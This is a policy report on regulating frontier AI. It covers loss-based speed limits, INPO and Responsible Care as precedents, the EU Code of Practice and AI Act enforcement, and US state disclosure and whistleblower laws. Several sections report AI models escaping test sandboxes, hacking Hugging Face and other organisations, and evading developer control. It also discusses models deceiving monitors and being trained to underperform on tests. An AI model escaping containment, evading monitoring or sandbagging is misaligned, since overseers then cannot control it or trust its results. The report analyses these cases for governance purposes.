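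Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit:

- Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.
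- Companies could game it. A developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the finished model any weaker.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

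Outside evidence supports his first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and researchers into whatever the cap didn't cover.

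Even with a better measure, the proposal would lack the parts that matter most in the example of Ash and Elm. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The exchange did create some openness between rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic responded with its own data within two weeks.

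### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries tried self-governance after disasters, with very different results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants realised that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes its history. INPO sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant every couple of years. It grades the plants, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how theirs compare. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

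Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO had criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years, but little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator, because a company that ignored its peers risked having the regulator close its plant.

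Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. The drop wasn't all INPO's doing, because government rules also became much stricter. Both INPO and the government also missed a problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid down to a thin lining.

The chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours, but at first they reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that did little. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government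 data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members were improving more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join to improve their reputation and then do nothing.

However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found, in a 2013 study, that Responsible Care had made accidents at members' plants considerably less likely. The programme seems to have worked better where companies bore more of the harm themselves, since an explosion can destroy a company's own property and kill its own workers, while pollution spreads beyond the plant.

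The nuclear and chemical industries differed in many ways, so no one can prove which difference mattered most. But INPO had inspections by people who understood the work, consequences for bad results, and a regulator with the power to close plants. Responsible Care had none of these in its early years, though chemical companies were still subject to ordinary environmental law.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
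|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Dozens | Well over a hundred in the programme | About five to ten in the US |
| One accident threatens all | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rivals for the same customers | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Inspections by peers | Regular | None at first | Occasional tests of each other's models |
| Cost of a bad result | Premiums, peer pressure, possible closure | Little | Mostly reputation |

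Frontier AI has few developers, and they partly share the same risk, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all. But a disaster might also send that developer's customers to its rivals. The accident at Three Mile Island could not do this, because most American power companies then had regional monopolies. This lack of competition made it easy for nuclear engineers to show each other their mistakes. An AI developer that let a competitor's staff inspect its training would give away its most valuable secrets, and an agreement among rivals to slow down might break competition law.

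The companies have taken small steps in this direction. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are closer to INPO's inspectors, and they avoid the problem of secrets because they don't work for a competitor. The regulator is the weakest point, because the US government has used export controls against particular models but has no standing body that inspects developers and can close down an unsafe operation. Without such a body, a company that ignores its evaluators risks much less than Philadelphia Electric did.

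### The United Kingdom's reliance on cooperation

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has examined models from leading developers, but it relies on their voluntary cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the UK had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

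A parliamentary committee with members from three parties has called for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, calls the institute's work invaluable and credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But it warns that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the government disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model. Its recommendations do not bind the government.

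The committee's most important concern is about disagreement. A company loses little by cooperating with testers who can only advise it, so friendly relations so far don't show what would happen if the institute wanted to stop a valuable release. The UK also has less leverage than the US or the EU, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it would be hard to apply to training, so Britain would probably still have to ask companies for access at that stage.

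## Technical standards and codes of practice

A safety standard is a stated requirement or method that someone can use to check a developer's safety practices, whether or not the standard is legally binding. Companies that write their own frameworks also choose their own tests and thresholds, so a government that wants to hold them all to the same level needs a common standard. It then has to decide how precise that standard should be and who should write it.

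### Four ways to write one duty

Suppose lawmakers want developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. They could write the duty in at least four ways (these wordings are invented):

- A principle: "A developer must understand its model's dangerous capabilities well enough to manage the risks."
- A specific rule: "Before release, a developer must put these 500 questions to a version of the model without refusal training, and report any score above 60%."
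- A process requirement: "A developer must write a testing plan, put a qualified person in charge of it, keep the results and review the plan every year."
- An outcome requirement: "Novices must be no more likely to complete the steps of making a pathogen with the model than with a search engine."

A rule that specifies a 500-question test is the easiest kind to enforce, because an inspector can ask every model the same questions and compare the scores. It also goes out of date fastest. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on Anthropic's virology questions with images, so a rule based only on whether a model beats the experts would no longer distinguish between leading models. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the specified questions.

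A process requirement leaves records for an inspector, but a company can faithfully carry out a poor plan. An outcome requirement comes closest to what the public cares about and lets the developer find the cheapest way to meet it, but it is expensive to check. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a set of harmless practice steps with a search engine, and 20% can with the model. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

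The principle can cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But a company and a regulator can honestly disagree about what "well enough" means, and the regulator may have to go to court to settle it.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett et al., 2024) treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and argues that lawmakers should choose a point on it separately for each requirement. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles work better when the regulator is unsure which behaviour would best serve its aim.

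"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that lawmakers start with high-level principles, have regulators watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. The requirements should probably become more rule-based over time. These recommendations are based on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

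Those assumptions fit some duties better than others. Computer security is an old field, so a rule that everyone with access to the model weights must use a physical security key would probably remain useful. Testing whether a model is hiding its abilities is much newer, and a detailed protocol written today could be obsolete within a year.

The recommendations also depend on each other. If a legislature adopts the principles but doesn't fund oversight, each company decides what the principles mean, and the result is close to self-governance.

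### The standards bodies

Most technical standards come from committees that work by consensus. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, to which national standards organisations send experts, many from industry. The committee circulates drafts until enough countries approve. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside certifiers can check compliance, and in January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

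ISO/IEC 42001 consists almost entirely of process requirements. It applies equally to a frontier developer and a bank with a chatbot, and it sets no capability threshold at which a developer must hold a model back. Certification is some evidence that a company is well organised, but very little that its models are safe.

In Europe, a joint committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes harmonised standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. But the European Commission asked the committee for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not on frontier models. The committee missed its April 2025 deadline.

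The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, including an AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation that uses AI. Its AI Safety Institute wrote a document more relevant to frontier developers, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and produced two drafts before being renamed CAISI. In January 2026 CAISI issued draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models.

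The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has the narrowest focus. In 2025 it published technical reports on capability assessment, safeguards and third-party assessment. These describe what its members do and where they disagree, which makes them useful for drafting a standard, but nobody has to follow them.

| Text | Starting point | Publication | Specific to frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
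| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committee formed in 2017 | December 2023 | No |
| JTC 21's standards | Commission's request, May 2023 | First draft for public comment, October 2025 | No |
| NIST's risk framework | Act of Congress, January 2021 | January 2023 | No |
| NIST's misuse guidance | Executive order, October 2023 | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessment | Forum founded in July 2023 | April 2025 | Yes |
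| EU Code of Practice | First meeting, September 2024 | July 2025 | Yes, in its safety chapter |

The starting points aren't strictly comparable, since a committee or forum also does other work. Still, a general text normally takes two years, while Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. The EU's Code was the quickest to reach a final text, probably because a small group of experts drafted it and the law set a deadline, which they missed by about two months.

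### The EU's four duties and the Code

The EU is the clearest case of co-regulation for frontier AI. The AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model basic duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, have four more duties. The Act states these four in a few lines each, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting them.

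| Duty in the AI Act | What a signatory of the Code promises |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | State-of-the-art tests for each systemic risk, by qualified people with enough time, computing power and access |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | A safety framework, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards, and a report on each model |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | Procedures for finding incidents, with reporting deadlines that depend on severity |
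| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | A stated security goal that names the kinds of attacker to withstand, and measures that achieve it |

Most of the chapter is about the second duty. A signatory must look for any systemic risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It defines tiers of risk, normally by what the model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin. If a developer considers a test score of 80 unacceptable, and the test might understate the model's ability by 10 points, it should treat 70 as the limit. A signatory goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and explains why in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

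The Code's approach closely resembles the companies' own frameworks. It improves on them by requiring every signatory to cover the same four risks and show its reasoning to a public authority. But each company still chooses its own tiers, so two signatories could both comply while releasing models that differ considerably in how dangerous they are. The Code consists mostly of process requirements, with some principles, such as that tests be "state of the art".

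Commitment 8 of the Code, on who inside the company is responsible for risk, shows how much interpretation such a text needs. Its first measure requires the developer to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. The other two measures concern resources for those people and a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains what the commitment means, using the principle of proportionality and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. Principles tend to become rules through later guidance of this kind. The report came out 15 months after the Code, and companies had to comply in the meantime without the checklist.

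### Signing, signing in part and refusing

The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, though signing doesn't give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, and it has to take their Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions.

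The first list of full signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

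xAI's decision is informative because the safety chapter looks like the heaviest of the three for a frontier developer. If a company with a light framework of its own could accept it, the safety measures were probably not out of reach for the others. However, xAI may have signed because the chapter leaves it so much choice.

### Relief for similar models and smaller companies

One of the Code's two main ways of keeping its demands proportionate is to require less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have been through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to make the comparison. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. The developer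 can then skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise generally calls for, and need not publish a summary of its Model Report.

It is sensible to exempt a new model from repeat testing if benchmarks show that it is no more capable than a model already found safe, because repeating every expensive test on a slightly cheaper copy would add little. The comparison also protects against gradual drift, since a model even a little more capable than the last one should fail it if the benchmarks are good. The weak point is that a developer could choose benchmarks that both models answer almost perfectly, which would not reveal an increase in ability.

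The second kind of relief lets smaller companies get help from the AI Office and comply in simpler ways. In EU law, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. Birch, the invented laboratory that spent $12 billion but earned almost nothing, could therefore qualify if it had 200 employees and no large corporate owner. The AI Office would have to keep in mind that a company with few staff and little revenue can still pose a large risk.

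### The first months of enforcement

The four duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with yearly revenue above about $12 billion, 3% is more than the $365 million that one year-long violation could cost under the FRONTIER Act.

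The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about the four duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. More than 30 companies received requests, but Cornelißen notes that most of the requests went to companies not already talking to the Office informally.

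Several incidents soon tested the Office. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on another incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and reached the software repository RubyGems. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

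In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

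Four months is too short to call this a failure, and a regulator should gather evidence before it punishes anyone. But capacity is a problem. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Schuett et al. made their case for principles conditional on close oversight, which a unit of that size will struggle to provide for dozens of developers.

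### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Commission may also have a legal problem, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both of the July disclosures concerned tests. Soares quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, centred on concepts such as "placing on the market" that are hard to apply to an unreleased model.

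The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the duties much better. A developer can hardly assess the risk of losing control of a model if the assessment starts only after the period when that is most likely to happen. But courts have to give the exemption some meaning. One way to reconcile the two is to treat an escape as evidence about a developer's overall risk assessment, including for models it already sells. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

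The Code cannot settle whether the Act applies to a test, because the Code is only a way of complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in the Code to assess risk throughout a model's life, but if a court decided that the Act did not apply to a test, the Commission could not fine a company for breaking the Code during that test.

### The simplification package

The EU changed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 through a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The package left the four duties for frontier models in place, and enforcement began on schedule.

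The Commission proposed the delay partly because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The frontier duties did not have this problem because they had the Code. This is a considerable practical advantage of a code written quickly by experts, even if its text is looser than a technical standard's.

### Who should hold the pen?

Legislators can write existing industry practice into law, as California and New York largely do by requiring each large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Companies know such requirements are feasible because they already meet them, and legislators can pass them without first building a technical agency. But a company can lower its own standard by rewriting its framework. A standard based on the average of all the companies' frameworks would also be low, since by SaferAI's ratings, a framework that combined the best existing practices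 would score roughly three times as high as the median one.

Companies may also leave things out when they advise lawmakers. Of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law had no security measures. CSIS found this surprising, given how valuable model weights are to a developer. Anthropic protects its weights under its own policy, so the omission doesn't show that it neglects security, but it is a reason for someone other than the company to check which measures a proposal includes.

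Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The AI Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate, which gave companies a good reason to negotiate seriously. Still, large developers can send more lawyers and engineers than a charity can. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

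Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Better drafting would not solve that problem. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants a federal regulator to set binding minimum standards for frontier developers' frameworks and revise those standards on a fixed cycle. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still publish its own framework, covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and autonomy.

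ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should have real input, but says that "input is different from authorship". The regulator would also draw on CAISI's analysis, independent research and inspection findings. If one company showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. If a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI says further development or deployment should stop until they resolved the disagreement.

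One objection is that the government may not know enough to write good standards. An agency could copy what the companies give it, leaving them in effect to write their own standards, or it could write requirements that sound strict but test the wrong thing. ARI's reliance on inspections partly addresses this, because examiners who see inside several companies can compare them in a way that no single developer can. This depends on Congress funding enough examiners.

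ARI's rule that standards must never fall below a level already set poses a harder problem. It would prevent the kind of loosening companies have done on their own, but it could also preserve mistakes. ARI allows technical requirements to relax as safety science advances, provided the public's margin of safety does not shrink. Suppose a standard requires blocking 99% of dangerous requests, and researchers then find that those requests are only a tenth as dangerous as they feared. Blocking 90% would then produce the same expected harm the regulator originally accepted, because ten times as many requests would get through but each would do a tenth of the damage. The regulator could permit this if the law defined the margin as expected harm, but not if it defined the margin as the share of requests blocked. Since nobody can measure expected harm well, a cautious regulator would probably keep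 the 99% requirement. That conflicts with the idea that precautionary measures should be provisional, though ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Despite the argument about authorship, the EU and ARI models are similar in that companies contribute to the text and a public authority decides whether it is good enough. The bigger difference is that Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code and offer to comply in another way, whereas no covered developer could opt out of ARI's minimum. An opt-out is useful if a developer has a better test than the one in the text, but the regulator then has to judge each alternative separately, and an office with a few dozen staff can do that for only a few companies.

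## Laws that require disclosure and incident reports

Under a disclosure law, a company still writes its own safety framework, but it has to publish the framework and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. California passed the first such law for frontier developers in the United States, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. All three laws work like this:

1. A large developer publishes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then has to follow it.
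2. When it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
3. It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to the state.
5. It can face a civil penalty if it fails to do any of this, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

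A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### The three statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its main provisions, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Illinois followed in July with S.B. 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

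| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
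| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
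| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* mistakenly gives New York's start date as 1 July 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets it as 1 January 2027. The Illinois statute has no general start date, so the table uses the date in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

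The penalties are small for the companies they cover. They apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a developer's yearly revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the EU can fine a developer 3% of its yearly revenue for one violation.

New York and Illinois also require a kind of registration. To develop or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contact people and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. California charges no such fee. Reports under its law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

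### Which incidents count

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
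- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a spy copied a model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. This fits poorly with the law's purpose of warning the government early. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the government would already know about most events that killed people or caused a billion dollars of damage.

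### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage seems to have been limited, so the event could be reportable under the state laws only through the deception category, which has three conditions.

The models would have to have deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena note that they may have used every means available without trying to hide what they were doing.

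The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was probably met, because the statute excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

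The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody and so fell far short of mass casualties. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. This event involved both, so the doubt is about its scale rather than its type.

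California considered the attack to be below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A court could disagree if OpenAI's records showed that the models had hidden their actions from its monitors and could have caused far more damage. The law is awkward here because a company has to settle these difficult questions before it knows whether it must report, but the state needs the report to investigate them.

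### When the clock would have started

Even if the event were reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew about it, and the accounts conflict. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, contends that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

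Those signals matter more in New York and Illinois than in California. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, which might let a company wait until it has finished investigating. In the other two states, the 72 hours start once the company has learned enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off its formal conclusion. But it is unclear whether a company has "learned" a fact if an alert reached its systems and no employee understood it.

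The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets incident-reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

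The table assumes that OpenAI knew enough on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, so their deadlines are hypothetical.

| Rule | Would the attack be reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Doubtful | 19 July |
| EU Code | Probably | 21 July |
| California | Doubtful; the state thought not | 31 July |

Whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach depends on how serious it was, whether it affected anyone in the EU, and whether the AI Act covers tests at all. OpenAI's argument on the last point is weaker than it might seem, because an exemption for research before release does not obviously protect a model already on the market. OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release" but did not describe the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, that way. The European Commission has also concluded that OpenAI should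 have reported a similar escape in May, which suggests that it interprets the reporting duty broadly.

The answer would be clearest under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident and, unlike the state laws, does not require that someone be hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape even if the models had never reached Hugging Face.

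OpenAI told the public about the attack within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, and a spokesperson said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. A mandatory report might have contained less, because the states require little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena would therefore widen the duty to report to include events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. Under their proposal, companies could file a brief notice during the emergency, and officials could demand details later.

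A wider reporting duty would produce more reports of trivial incidents. But a short notice costs a company very little, so the proportionality argument for a threshold as high as mass casualties is weak. A high threshold makes more sense for expensive duties, such as a full outside investigation.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California has had to rely on other laws to pursue OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in September (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than S.B. 53. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

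*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also complained that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

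Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned about most of these incidents because it investigated one that had become public. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. As far as outsiders can tell, public attention led to the release of information that the reporting law had not. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

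### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that a company's own reports leave out. S.B. 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, so they can still be protected if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

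An employee who sues must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report. This helps employees a great deal, because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone and holds most of the evidence about its motives.

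The special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

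Illinois has much the same protection and adds its emergency management agency to the list, but its frontier law lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. The New York act has no whistleblower section, so employees there are protected only by the state's general labour law.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

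The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

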